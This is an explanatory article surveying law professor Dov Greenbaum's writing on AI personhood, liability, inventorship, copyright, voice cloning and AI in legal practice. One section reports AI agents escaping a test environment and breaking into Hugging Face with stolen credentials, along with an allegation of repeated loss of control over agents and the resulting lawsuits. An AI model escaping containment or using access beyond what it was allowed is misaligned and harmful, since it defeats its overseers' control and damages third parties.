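# Dov Greenbaum on the Law, Ethics and Regulation of AI

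## Dov Greenbaum's career, institute and writing

Dov Greenbaum is a law professor in Israel who works on the legal and ethical problems of new technologies, including gene editing, space mining and artificial intelligence. He teaches at Reichman University, a private university in Herzliya, and has headed its Zvi Meitar Institute for Legal Implications of Emerging Technologies since at least 2015. He has written about who should be held responsible for harm caused by AI, whether AI can be an author or an inventor, how lawyers should use it and how governments should regulate it. Much of this writing consists of short newspaper columns, nearly all published before ChatGPT's release, so the date of each view matters.

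Greenbaum came to law from biology. According to Reichman University, he has a doctorate in genetics and bioinformatics (the use of computing to analyze biological data) from Yale and a law degree from the University of California, Berkeley. He received the doctorate in 2004. He also holds degrees or postdoctoral fellowships from Yeshiva University, Stanford and ETH Zurich.

According to *Prof. Dov Greenbaum*, his speaker biography for the Cyber Week conference, he then worked as a litigator in Silicon Valley and a patent prosecutor in Israel. His litigation concerned biological medicines and other pharmaceuticals. Patent prosecutors draft patent applications and argue for them before the patent office. Greenbaum did this work at the Reinhold Cohn group until he took over the institute, and the patents he drafted covered robotics, software, computer hardware and defense.

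This background explains much of what he later wrote. Anyone who drafts patents has to name an inventor on each application, so Greenbaum routinely dealt with the question of who devised an invention before he considered it in relation to machines. He is also a Certified Information Privacy Professional, and privacy is one of the most persistent topics in his columns. He has kept his ties to biology too. Reichman University's English-language faculty page, *Prof. Dov Greenbaum*, lists a joint appointment at Yale as adjunct professor of molecular biophysics and biochemistry.

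### The Zvi Meitar Institute

The institute is named after Zvi Meitar, an Israeli lawyer who founded a large commercial law firm in 1962 and later gave money to education and culture. Meitar set up the institute in October 2014, at what was then the Interdisciplinary Center Herzliya, and died in July 2015. The institute included AI among its subjects from the start. Hayadan, an Israeli science news site, reported in January 2016 that Meitar, a week before his death, had sent Greenbaum a copy of the book *Rise of the Robots*.

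The Zvi Meitar Institute says its purpose is to raise public awareness and provide "policy direction" on the repercussions of new technologies. It describes its scholarly work as papers, books and textbooks. For governments, companies and nonprofit groups, it plans short summaries of the issues a technology raises, draft statutes, and amicus briefs, which are arguments that an outsider submits to a court in someone else's case. It also lists newspaper opinion pages as one way to reach the public. Greenbaum's columns fit that description and can reasonably be read, in part, as the institute's public education work.

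Greenbaum also created the institute's student program, which began in the 2016–17 academic year. The year-long program, taught in English, admits final-year and some graduate students from every school of the university and requires no legal or technical background. The Zvi Meitar Institute's *Emerging Technologies Program 2026-2027* (2026), a call for applications, offers about 15 places. Applicants need a grade average of at least 85, and those who reach the interview must present an emerging technology and discuss the concerns it raises. Students earn 13 credits, six of them for a research project with a government ministry, a startup or a larger company. The project takes five to seven hours a week outside class and should produce something the partner can use.

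In its 2022–23 booklet, the Zvi Meitar Institute described five projects by the previous year's class. One group studied facial recognition software used on children and found that companies marketed it as one thing and used it as another, and that laws written to protect adults were often too narrow to cover minors. A second group studied "rules as code", which means translating legislation into a form that a computer can execute. They concluded that any government trying it must attend to software bugs and leave people to decide which laws suit the method. The other projects covered digital twins in medicine (computer models of individual patients), the environmental cost of fashion, and whether a person could upload their consciousness to an AI.

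Two years later the topics had changed, and AI was one among many. The Zvi Meitar Institute's *Emerging Technologies Program 2024-2025* (2024) describes projects on climate engineering, anti-satellite activity, anti-aging treatments, the collection of prisoners' genetic data for medicine, and AI that gathers intelligence from public sources.

It is harder to tell how much this work has changed the law. The institute lists Israel's Ministry of Transport among its past partners, and it has taken students to present their work at Oxford and at Arizona State University. Its project descriptions are good evidence of what Greenbaum teaches but weak evidence of his influence, because they end with the students' recommendations and do not mention any statute, regulation or judgment that resulted from them.

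Greenbaum probably still directs the institute in 2026. The last dated confirmation is from February 2025, when Reichman University's *Responsible AI* (2025), a news item about a conference on AI regulation, named him as the institute's head. An undated staff page also lists him as director. The institute held another conference on AI regulation in November 2025 and recruited students in May 2026, but its call for applications names no director.

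### The ELSI approach

Greenbaum's introductory course for these students is about ELSI, the ethical, legal and social implications of science. The term comes from genetics. When the United States began the Human Genome Project in 1990, its leaders set aside a small share of the budget to study how the science might affect people, such as whether insurers could use a genetic test against a customer or who may see a patient's results. They wanted this work done alongside the science, before problems arose.

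ELSI involves working out what a technology can do and to whom, then going through its ethical, legal and social problems in turn to find where existing rules do not fit. The method is not specific to genetics. By 2024 Greenbaum had widened the course to include psychological and entrepreneurial implications and renamed it "ELSI+".

Privacy is one area where the approach carries over to AI. In *Genomics and Privacy*, Greenbaum, Sboner and colleagues (2011) described a conflict within genetics. The field had developed by sharing data freely, but sequencing individuals' genomes made it possible to identify them. Deleting the name from a genome does not make it anonymous, because the sequence belongs to one person (or to a pair of identical twins), and anyone with a second sample of that person's DNA can match the two. Greenbaum and his co-authors added that the size of the data made it hard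 to share and worsened the privacy problem, and they warned that privacy concerns might soon close off data sets that researchers needed.

Most of the reasoning about genomes also applies to faces. A face identifies its owner even without a name attached, and the owner cannot replace it after a leak, as one would a password. Greenbaum and Sharon Nakar wrote about facial recognition in a 2017 law review article. The students who worked on AI and public sources in 2023–24 went further and examined software that finds patterns across social media, news and public records, where each item may reveal little on its own. Their proposed remedies included differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise to results so that nobody can tell from them whether a given person's data was included.

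The analogy is weaker on consent. A volunteer in a genome study normally signs a consent form and deals with an institution that has an ethics committee. Someone whose holiday photographs end up in a face database has usually not agreed to this and may never learn of it. AI can also infer a sensitive fact from data that seemed harmless when a company collected it, which is a problem for laws that protect a fixed list of sensitive categories such as health or religion. Greenbaum saw this problem fairly early. In an August 2019 column, as CTech's *Dov Greenbaum* summarizes it, he proposed classifying personal data by how accurately it describes an individual, even if it does not identify them. On such a scale, a long shopping history could rank above a single blood-pressure reading.

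ELSI is better at finding problems than at ranking them. It always reveals the conflict between privacy and open research, but it has no rule for how much of one to give up for the other. This matters when reading Greenbaum, because a writer trained in ELSI can raise many fair concerns about a technology without saying how to resolve any of them.

### The writings and their dates

Greenbaum's academic work is as varied as his students' projects. Reichman University lists eight articles for 2017, on subjects that include 3D printing and shipping law, genetic testing in college sports, and the use of the television comedy *Silicon Valley* to teach intellectual property. One, *Danger Will Robinson?*, concerns AI in the practice of law. Greenbaum's name comes last on six of the eight, after one to four co-authors. In the life sciences the supervisor is listed last, which suggests that he wrote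 these articles with students, so some sentences in them may not be his own. He also edited *Cyberbiosecurity* (2023), a collection on the security risks where biology meets computing.

The columns are far more numerous. They appeared in CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli financial newspaper Calcalist, whose author pages list 119 of them. The first, from December 2017, is about the regulation of Bitcoin. Greenbaum wrote 15 in 2018, 44 in 2019, 39 in 2020, six in 2021 and 12 in 2022. The latest on the list, from January 22, 2023, is about VALL-E, a Microsoft system that imitates voices.

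Thirteen of the columns have AI, or a product of it such as a chatbot or a deepfake, in the title or summary. Including those on delivery robots, crewless ships, facial recognition, smart speakers and similar technologies, the total is a little over twenty, or about a fifth of all the columns. Only two of the AI columns, the VALL-E piece and one on ChatGPT, came after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The ChatGPT column appeared on December 8 under the misspelled byline "Dov Geenbaum", so it is easy to miss in a search.

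In the academic year when the students worked on rules as code, digital twins and fashion, Greenbaum also published a column on each of those subjects. This supports the view that the columns are a by-product of the institute's work.

A column is limited evidence of Greenbaum's settled views. It shows what he thought worth raising on a given day, and sometimes it contains a definite proposal, such as the 2019 scheme for sensitive data, but it has little room for exceptions or replies to objections. Columns are also usually tied to something topical, in Greenbaum's case often a film or a Jewish holiday. He wrote about military AI for Hanukkah and about AI becoming more human-like for Yom Kippur. Headlines are even weaker evidence, because at most newspapers an editor writes them.

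In a lawyer's 800-word newspaper article, it is also easy to confuse what courts currently hold with what the writer thinks they ought to hold. A sentence such as "only humans can be authors" could be either. A position deserves more weight if Greenbaum repeats it over several years or argues for it at length in a journal. If he floated an idea only once, in 2018, it is safest to assume only that he held it then.

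Besides his columns, Greenbaum has written opinion pieces for the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Legal Talk Network's *Dov Greenbaum* page lists a February 2019 podcast appearance tied to the Global Legal Hackathon, a competition to build legal software. Most of the evidence for his views on AI falls between the lecture that Hayadan reported in January 2016 and the VALL-E column of January 2023. The lack of later material doesn't show whether his views have changed since then.

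### Personhood, tort and liability

Greenbaum's writing on AI often uses three legal terms. One is *legal personhood*, the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law. Humans have it, and so do corporations, which can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. A legal person need not have every right that humans have; a corporation, for example, cannot vote or marry. Greenbaum devoted a column to legal personhood in March 2019, and CTech summarized its question as whether AI should have legal accountability as well as rights.

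A *tort* is a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone, for which a court can order compensation. "Civil" means that the injured person brings the case, whereas the state brings a criminal case. The most common tort is negligence. To win a negligence case, the injured person must generally show that the other party owed them a duty to take care, failed to meet it, and caused the harm through that failure.

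*Liability* is legal responsibility for harm, and it doesn't always depend on fault. A driver who causes a crash by running a red light is liable because the driver was at fault. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Likewise, an employer is often liable for an employee's carelessness.

In his lecture, as Hayadan reported it, Greenbaum started from a case in which a robot that runs on AI causes damage, and asked whether AI is a tool or a new type of creature with moral obligations. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. If AI is a tool, the pedestrian's lawyer has to find the right human or company to sue. This might be the company that runs the robot, on the ground that its staff ignored a warning, or the manufacturer, on the ground that the braking software was defective. The pedestrian cannot sue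 the robot, which is legally property and has no money to pay with. Whether the robot itself should be a defendant is worth asking only if AI is a new type of creature with moral obligations.

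## Whether an AI can be liable, an author or an inventor

Greenbaum ended his 2016 lecture, as Hayadan reported it, without deciding whether AI is a tool or a new type of creature. He also asked the narrower questions of whether an AI is more like a pet, a child or an employee, who owns what a machine invents, and whether freedom of speech covers a machine that can talk. He returned to most of these questions in his columns over the next seven years. He reached some definite answers about creative work and cloned voices, but mostly continued to ask questions about harm.

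Greenbaum didn't work through the comparison with pets, children and employees. Each gives a different result when the delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian.

If the law treats the robot like an animal, its owner pays. In Israel a dog's owner must usually compensate anyone it injures, even if the owner took every care, so the pedestrian would not need to explain what went wrong in the software. But a dog has no manufacturer, and a rule copied from dog law would put the whole cost on the company that runs the robot, even when the company that built it was at fault.

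Comparing a robot to a child is worse for the pedestrian. In common-law countries, parents are liable for supervising a child badly, not simply for being parents, so a robot company that could show good supervision would owe nothing. The comparison does fit machines that learn, because a programmer controls only part of what the machine learns, as a parent does with a child.

Comparing the robot to an employee suits the pedestrian better, because an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness and usually has money. However, the employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would have to decide what a reasonably careful robot would have done. Under all three comparisons, compensation comes mainly from a human or a company, and the pedestrian does not need to sue the robot.

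### The argument from corporations

Greenbaum's main argument for treating an AI as a legal person is that the law already treats corporations as persons. Greenbaum (2018), in *For Law and Lawyers, Artificial Intelligence Spells a Major Headache*, pointed out that a corporation can have free speech, criminal liability and even religion, and asked "why not an AI?" He filled in the argument six months later. Greenbaum (2019), in *Can a Golem Have a Birthday and Other Questions of Legal Personhood*, took as his example the Golem of Prague, an artificial man from Jewish folklore. The two columns together give roughly this argument:

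1. A legal person need not be human. Corporations already have this status, mostly because it is economically efficient, and they can even be guilty of crimes.
2. The rights of such persons can grow. The US Supreme Court upheld a corporation's right to pay for political broadcasts in *Citizens United* (2010) and its right to act on religious beliefs in *Hobby Lobby* (2014).
3. An autonomous AI is also a non-human that can affect other people's property and safety.
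4. So the fact that an AI is not human is no reason, by itself, to deny it legal personhood.

This shows only that a legislature could make an AI a legal person, not that it should. Greenbaum's examples also include non-humans that lost in court. In 2018 a US appeals court refused to let a macaque sue for copyright infringement, and New York's highest court refused to free captive chimpanzees.

Greenbaum himself raised the main objection, that a corporation always has at least one human involved in its actions, whereas an AI can act on the world without one. The objection is stronger than his short account suggests. In *Hobby Lobby*, the court protected the company's religious beliefs to protect those of the family that owned it. An AI that acts for nobody has no such people behind it. It also owns no assets, so a person who won a case against it could not collect, as they could from a corporation.

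One way to make an AI liable is to give it money to pay damages. Greenbaum described a European Parliament committee's proposal for "electronic personhood", meant mostly to make it easier to settle who is responsible when an autonomous machine commits a tort. He expected it to work through compulsory liability insurance. The European Commission decided against the proposal. Insurance would help victims, but it doesn't require the AI to be a legal person. Israel requires car owners to insure against injuries to other people, though cars aren't legal persons, and it could require the same of robot owners.

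Opponents of the European proposal argued that manufacturers would take less care if their machines were responsible for themselves. Nizan Geslevich Packin and Ori Freiman made a similar point in Calcalist, quoted on the University of Haifa's *In the News* page, that debates about whether algorithms have rights let corporations present bad outcomes as "the AI's responsibility". This is a serious problem for AI personhood, because a company could make a legal person with few assets responsible for a risky product and leave the injured with nobody worth suing.

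Greenbaum also offered an argument for AI personhood from criminal law. It may be hard to convict someone of helping an AI commit a crime if the AI cannot commit one. If the law treated the AI as capable of crime, its human accomplices would become liable, even if no court could punish the AI. The benefit is probably small, because criminal law already treats a person who uses a child or an unwitting courier to commit a crime as the one who committed it, and prosecutors could say the same of a person who uses an AI. Personhood would matter mainly where the human helped the AI without directing it, for example by renting servers to an agent that the human knew was running its own fraud.

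Greenbaum ultimately predicted, but did not recommend, that the law would grant AI limited personhood once this became convenient and commercially necessary. Seven months later, in *To Err Is (Not Necessarily) Human* (Greenbaum, 2019), he gave a different reason, which was that people are more likely to consider giving AI rights and liabilities as it becomes more human-like. He thought that AI with both human failings and legal status was at least a decade away. The two reasons don't fit together well. His own cases favor convenience as the explanation, since corporations became legal persons without resembling humans at all and chimpanzees did not despite resembling them.

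Other writers have drawn the opposite lesson from the same folklore. *From the tree of knowledge and the golem of Prague* (2020), an article on Jewish ethics and autonomous cars, uses golem legends to warn that granting moral personhood to machines is dangerous.

### Artificial limbs, brain interfaces and ships

In the 2018 column, Greenbaum gave a more practical example. Some artificial limbs contain an AI that predicts a movement from similar past movements and carries it out, with or without the wearer's active approval. Greenbaum asked who is responsible if the limb starts a routine movement that results in a tort, but he gave no answer.

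Ordinary tort law can partly settle who is liable. Suppose a man reaches for a cup, and the arm completes the grip and breaks the finger of someone reaching for the same cup. The man is liable if he was careless, perhaps because he ignored a warning that the grip was faulty. If he did nothing wrong, the injured person can argue that the manufacturer is liable because the arm was defective. A force limit or a sensor that detects skin might have prevented the injury at little cost, and its absence would be good evidence of a defect.

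The difficult case is when the arm worked as designed and its prediction was reasonable but wrong. Nobody was careless and a court may find no defect, so the injured person could get nothing. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, a law article on robots that run on AI, argues that strict liability, negligence and compulsory no-fault insurance are all inadequate, mainly because robots lack personhood and nobody can reliably predict or explain what they do. It proposes rules to supplement the existing ones. No-fault insurance would at least compensate the injured person, though it gives the manufacturer little reason to build a safer arm unless the premiums depend on its safety record.

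A brain-machine interface, which turns brain activity into commands for a device, makes the wearer's responsibility much less clear. In the lecture, Greenbaum imagined a chip triggered by the subconscious and asked whether the person or the chip would be guilty. By 2018 he had made the question more specific, writing that research suggested the AI works best when it reads a part of the brain associated with the preconscious, or activity that comes before awareness. He asked whether the wearer would be responsible if such a device committed a crime, or whether this would be like something a person does while sleepwalking.

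Criminal law generally requires a voluntary act as well as a guilty state of mind, and a sleepwalker's movements are not voluntary. Unlike a sleepwalker, who is unconscious throughout, the wearer is awake and might be able to stop the arm. Greenbaum argued that the law divides behavior into conscious and unconscious, and that this case fits neither.

Many such cases could probably be settled by asking whether the wearer had time to stop the movement after becoming aware of it, and what the wearer knew beforehand. If the device acts on a flash of anger before the wearer can suppress it, the wearer has done no more than someone who feels angry but keeps their hands still. But a driver who knows he has seizures can be guilty of a crime if he crashes while unconscious, because he chose to drive. A wearer who knew the arm had lashed out before, and kept using it in crowds, is in much the same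 position. Greenbaum didn't take the argument this far.

He was a little more definite about ships, though not about who pays. In *Now That Autonomous Vehicles Are a Reality, Are Autonomous Boats Next?*, Greenbaum (2019) observed that enforcement is harder when there is no crew to detain or to let inspectors aboard. There were then no rules on how to design or operate such vessels, and he urged the industry to develop best practices soon. In *Sail Ahoy, HAL*, Greenbaum (2019) identified a more immediate problem, which is that international conventions from 1972 and 1978 require ships to have lookouts and a master in charge. The owner of a crewless ship might break these rules and fail to qualify for insurance, which would leave an injured party with less to collect. He noted that countries define proper manning differently and that many might make allowances.

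Neither column covers who pays after a collision. Maritime law has a partial answer that Greenbaum didn't mention. In many countries a claimant can sue the ship itself, have a court seize it, and recover money from its sale. This works because the ship is valuable, even though it has no rights or intentions. A similar rule could apply to an expensive robot without making it a person.

### Harm by AI agents in 2026

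By 2026 these questions had reached the courts. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He calls this a public nuisance, a civil wrong against the community, and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them.

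The suit also relies on California's law against unfair business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The defendant is the company, and the claims concern what its people knew, did and said. California doesn't have to prove that the agents intended anything. This approach treats AI as a tool, although one that acted on its own, and avoids most of the difficulties Greenbaum raised. It doesn't settle who would compensate a victim such as Hugging Face, since the state is asking for changes and profits on the public's behalf.

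A criminal case would be harder. In a Hebrew article for the news site Ynet on who will pay for attacks by rogue AI, Raphael Kahan (2026) wrote that computer crime laws such as the American one require criminal intent, which code does not have. The law of agency, which holds one person responsible for another who acts on their behalf, also fits badly. Greenbaum warned in the golem column that AI personhood could force courts to rethink criminal intent. Kahan's analysis suggests that the problem arises even without personhood, whenever an AI agent does something no human intended.

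### Inventions without a human inventor

In his lecture, Greenbaum mentioned a recent US patent on a machine that would invent on its own, and asked whether patents on its inventions should belong to its developer, the machine or nobody. His later columns reported the law on this without saying what it should be. In *Will AI Ever Win a Golden Globe?*, Greenbaum (2020) noted that the European Patent Office had just refused applications that named an AI, DABUS, as the inventor.

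Stephen Thaler, who built DABUS, also filed two patent applications in Israel in August 2019, one of them for a food container. He said that the machine had devised both inventions without human involvement. The Registrar of Patents refused the applications in March 2023, and the Tel Aviv District Court upheld the refusal on December 31, 2025, in *Thaler v. Registrar of Patents, Designs and Trademarks*.

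The court's reasoning starts with ownership. Israeli law doesn't require an applicant to name the inventor, but an applicant who is not the inventor must explain how they came to own the invention. This can be through a transfer, an agreement or the operation of law (as when an heir inherits). Thaler had written that DABUS assigned the inventions to him, but he accepted that a machine cannot transfer anything, and he did not claim an agreement. He relied instead on an old doctrine that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, as a farmer owns the calves of his cow. The court found nothing in Israeli law that passes an AI's invention to anyone in this way, according to a summary by the law firm Gornitzky, *Can a patent be registered for an invention developed by an AI* (2026).

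Thaler also argued that the word "inventor" could include a machine. The judge, Tamar Avrahami, read it alongside the rest of the statute, under which an inventor can demand credit and cannot sign that right away, and the inventor's heirs can demand credit instead. Thaler replied that these provisions could be adapted for machines. Avrahami answered that a word normally has one meaning throughout a statute and that he had given no good reason for an exception. She accepted that words change meaning over time, but found no evidence that "inventor" had yet come to include machines in ordinary Hebrew. The legislative history also supported her reading, because lawmakers in 1967 had wanted to protect the inventor's rights, and Thaler did not claim that DABUS had any.

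Thaler's best argument was that patents reward people for disclosing inventions, and without them the owners of machines that invent may keep the results secret. According to S. Horowitz's *AI as an Inventor*, the Registrar had called such points weighty but left them to the legislature. The Registrar also doubted that protection in only a few countries would achieve much. Gornitzky lists South Africa as the only country to have accepted an application that names an AI.

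Greenbaum gives three possible owners in his lecture, and the ruling leaves only "nobody", at least when the applicant insists that no human took part. The ruling doesn't specify how much a human must contribute when using AI as an aid. S. Horowitz suggests that training the AI or setting its parameters may be enough to get a patent. That may be too optimistic, since a person who trains a general-purpose system has not necessarily devised the particular food container it produces.

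### Copyright in what an AI produces

Greenbaum began his discussion of copyright with a macaque that took a photographer's camera and photographed itself. He said in the lecture that the monkey probably took the picture, but that only people and corporations can hold copyright. He called this a simple case compared with an AI that writes books or makes films. In both cases, a work can look exactly like one that copyright protects and still have no author whom the law recognizes.

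In January 2020, Greenbaum thought it unclear whether an AI could be the legal author of a screenplay. Five months later, in *Makeup artists can teach an AI a thing or two*, Greenbaum (2020) offered a possible solution based on the American work-for-hire rule, which makes an employer the author of what an employee creates on the job. If an AI could count as an employee, a video game company could be the author of scenes that its AI drew. He supported this by pointing out that labor laws already cover some working animals.

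He recognized that the idea depends on what the rule requires. It might require only that the work is of a kind that copyright covers, in which case the employer could own it whoever made it. Or it might require that the employee first has a copyright for the employer to take over, in which case an AI's work probably wouldn't qualify. He supported the first reading with a case about a make-up artist, in which an appeals court said that a painted face could fall within the "broad ambit" of copyright. The case is weak support, because the court was deciding whether federal copyright law displaced the artist's other claims and did not hold that he had a copyright.

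The idea has since done badly in court. Thaler tried to register a picture made by another of his machines, listing himself as the picture's owner, and the US Copyright Office refused because an author must be human. A federal appeals court upheld that refusal in 2025, as the Tel Aviv District Court noted in its patent ruling. The appeals court also rejected Thaler's work-for-hire argument because a human must create the work in the first place.

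A week after ChatGPT's release, Greenbaum tried another approach in CTech's *Can we talk?* (2022), beginning with sentience, the capacity to feel or be aware. He wrote that each new AI seems to get closer to it, and described how Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, decided that the company's LaMDA system was conscious, partly because of a joke it made. Greenbaum did not say whether he agreed, and his legal argument does not depend on whether Lemoine was right.

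Greenbaum objected that copyright protects a text if a human wrote it but not if an AI produced the same words, which he called a "blatant bias". He proposed treating ChatGPT's output as a compilation of existing human writing. Since the US Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Feist*, a case about telephone books, copyright has protected a compilation only if its selection or arrangement is original. ChatGPT's output had the same rigid structure each time he tried it, so he concluded that it deserved no protection, at least for the time being. On this view the bias disappears, because a human's equally mechanical list would get no protection either.

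This argument has two weaknesses. Greenbaum partly relied on ChatGPT's description of itself, but a chatbot's account of how it works is poor evidence. A language model generates text piece by piece from patterns it learned in training and doesn't normally assemble stored passages. More importantly, the conclusion depends on the output being unoriginal. If an AI arranges its material in an original way, the compilation theory would favor protection, and a court that still refused it would have to rely on the author not being human. Greenbaum's quotation from the telephone-book case obscures this problem because he added the word "human" in brackets before "creativity", when whether the creativity must be human is the point in dispute.

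### Cloned voices

In January 2023, Greenbaum wrote about VALL-E, which can imitate a voice from a three-second recording. In CTech's *Microsoft's new voice mimicking AI VALL-E presents both opportunities and risks*, he asked whether a cloned voice infringes the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. Israel's Supreme Court recognized this right in 2004, and a 2016 ruling on Salvador Dalí's name made it transferable and allowed it to continue after the person's death.

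In American courts, Bette Midler won a case in 1988 over a commercial that used a singer who sounded like her, and Tom Waits won more than $2.5 million from a snack company in 1992 for the same reason. Greenbaum inferred that cloning a celebrity's voice for commercial purposes without consent could also infringe. But he asked why an AI should be any more liable than television comedians, who imitate famous people for a living, apparently without legal trouble.

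He proposed a test for cloned voices, borrowed from copyright law, which tends to favor parody over satire. A parody uses a work to comment on that work, while a satire uses it to comment on something else. Using a cloned voice to comment on its owner could therefore be fair use. If the purpose has nothing to do with the owner and any other voice would have worked as well, the use could infringe.

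The test is practical, and because it concerns the use of the voice, no one has to settle what an AI is before applying it. But it leaves out whether listeners know that the voice is fake, as a comedian's audience does. A fabricated recording in which a private person admits to theft is also "about" its target, so it might pass the test even though it does far more damage than a sketch. Greenbaum mentioned deception as one of the courts' concerns but didn't include it in his proposal.

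A New York case supports his decision to look beyond copyright. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) describes a ruling on claims that the company Lovo had cloned people's voices. The court dismissed their copyright claims over the cloned output because copyright protects a particular recording, not the sound of a voice, but it allowed their claims under New York's right-of-publicity law to proceed.

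## AI in the practice of law

Greenbaum joined an experiment on fair use, the copyright rule he later borrowed for his 2023 test of cloned voices. *Danger, Will Robinson?* (Ben-Ari, Frish, Lazovski and colleagues, 2017) described a plan to teach Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to analyze court rulings the way a lawyer does. Greenbaum's four co-authors were students or graduates of his university, and IBM's Watson team helped them.

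### The Watson experiment

American law gives judges four factors for deciding whether someone may use a copyrighted work without permission:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or educational
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the work

The statute doesn't set how much each factor counts, and the Supreme Court requires judges to weigh all four together, which makes the outcome hard to predict. In 1985 the court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. A program that only counted words would have got the case wrong, because the extract, though tiny, included the most valuable part of the book and cost the publisher a sale to another magazine.

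Ben-Ari and colleagues thought this difficulty made fair use a good exercise for an AI. They also chose it because it is federal law, so they didn't need a separate scheme for each state, and because the list of factors had changed little. They wanted Watson to work out why a party had won or lost, which they considered far harder than identifying the winner.

They began with a general scheme for reading any ruling, using seven variables: the court, the place and date, the parties, the legislation, the earlier rulings cited, the secondary literature and the judges. They left out other details, such as how often later courts had upheld a ruling, because each addition would require much more training data. They said they wanted only a prototype that could evaluate real claims better than chance.

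At first the authors looked only at the Second and Ninth Circuits, the federal appeals regions that include New York and California, where publishers and film companies bring many of their cases. Those circuits didn't have enough rulings, so they extended the search to every federal circuit. They and the Watson team settled on about 500 rulings. Each had roughly 20 to 25 sentences on fair use, which gave a training set of about 10,000 sentences.

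Each relevant sentence received three tags. The first marked the fewest words needed to classify the sentence. The second gave the factor it concerned, or identified it as part of the judge's deciding reasons or as a side remark. The third recorded whether it favored the plaintiff, the defendant or neither. For example, the sentence "The critic quoted only two lines of the poem" would be tagged as favoring the defendant on the factor of amount taken.

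Once trained, Watson was supposed to take a hypothetical case and return the best arguments for either side. The article reports no test of this, no measure of accuracy, and no example of a right or wrong answer. It is also unclear how far the work had got. The authors wrote that they were "currently conducting a pattern analysis" and, a paragraph later, that they had completed the planning phase and would implement the technology next.

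A fair test would have held back perhaps 100 of the rulings and compared Watson's predictions on them with always picking the side that wins more often. The data would have been a problem even if Watson had scored well, because the tagged sentences came from judges explaining decisions they had already made. A lawyer with a new client has only the facts, so a system that recognizes a judge's reasons may still be poor at predicting them.

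The article's conclusions go far beyond its experiment. It predicted that algorithms would settle most commercial disputes and that all but the most skilled litigators and corporate lawyers would eventually lose their jobs. Some lawyers would still work in court, in fast-changing fields and for clients who distrust computers. Law schools would have to teach statistics and data analysis.

The authors based these forecasts on the state of the legal market, citing overloaded courts, American spending on legal services of $437 billion a year, and a 2015 survey of law firms. In the survey, 58% of respondents said their firms were using technology to replace staff. Watson could replace paralegals in the view of 47%, first-year associates in the view of 35%, and experienced partners in the view of 13.5%. The share who said computers would never replace human practitioners fell from 46% in 2011 to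 20% in 2015.

Other figures are less reliable. The article says that funding for legal startups rose from $7 million in 2009 to $150 million in 2013, but the conclusion gives the 2013 figure as $450 million. It also credits Modria, an online system for settling disputes, with resolving over 50 million disputes a year in one passage and hundreds of millions in the next.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In a Hebrew article for Ynet, Lital Dobrovitsky (2026) reported that AI already drafts court pleadings in Israel and summarizes thousands of pages, cutting some of lawyers' and judges' work from days to minutes. Google has joined OpenAI and Anthropic in selling products for lawyers, and Nehama Almog (2026), writing in Hebrew for the trade site People and Computers, described a version whose answers link to their sources.

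### Malpractice and the cautious law firm

By September 2018 Greenbaum was asking why large law firms had been so slow to adopt such tools. He first pointed to hourly billing. If software cuts a contract review from ten hours to two, a firm that bills hourly loses eight hours of fees, whereas a firm that charges a fixed price keeps the saving. He added that firms are averse to risk and reluctant to replace their aging, custom-built computer systems until they have to.

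Greenbaum thought malpractice law, which covers negligence by professionals, might eventually force large firms to change. Once smaller firms used AI routinely, he argued, a large firm that refused might fear a lawsuit for failing to use the best tools available. He returned to the profession's slowness in a podcast for Legal Talk Network (2019).

An American shipping case from 1932, which Greenbaum didn't cite, gives the prediction some support. Two tugboats without working radios missed a weather warning and lost the barges they were towing. A federal appeals court held their owner responsible even though few tugs carried radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

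Courts usually treat professionals more leniently, however, and compare a lawyer's conduct with what competent colleagues ordinarily do. A lawyer who avoids AI is therefore fairly safe until most others use it. A client who sued would also have to prove that the software would have found something the lawyer missed, and that finding it would have changed the result.

Clients may be putting more pressure on firms than malpractice law does. Dobrovitsky reported that hourly billing is shrinking in Israel, and that clients now ask their lawyers why the proposed defense differs from the one Claude or Gemini suggested.

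A firm could be sued for refusing to use AI, but Greenbaum also gave firms a good reason to hesitate before using it. AI tools need a lot of data, which lawyers may carry across borders on phones and laptops. Even democratic countries sometimes search these devices without a warrant. If a customs officer reads a client's files, this can breach attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. The client may then sue the firm.

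Much of this data is now stored on an AI company's servers, so leaving the laptop at home no longer protects it. In a Hebrew article for the newspaper Globes, Amiram Gil (2026) described two American rulings with opposite outcomes. A New York court ordered the disclosure of a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude, while a Texas court held that privilege covered someone's use of ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. The rulings concern people who consulted a chatbot themselves, but a lawyer who pastes a client's documents into one has similar reason to worry.

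Greenbaum also warned in the column about evidence. Free software could already imitate a voice, and researchers at Berkeley had transferred one person's movements to another person in a video. He concluded that recordings of real people might no longer show what had happened. A party can submit a fake recording or dismiss a genuine one as fake. Courts can ask who made a recording and examine the original file, but this adds cost to cases that a recording once settled quickly.

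### Fabricated citations

So far, courts have mostly dealt with lawyers who used AI carelessly rather than lawyers who refused to use it. In the typical case, a filing cites rulings that don't exist.

A language model chooses each piece of text according to how likely it is to follow what came before. The model has learned the regular form of legal citations: two party names, a volume number, a page and a year. For a famous case, the most likely continuation is usually correct, because the citation appeared many times in the training data. For an obscure point of law, the model can produce a plausible citation to a case that doesn't exist, and nothing in this process checks the result against actual rulings.

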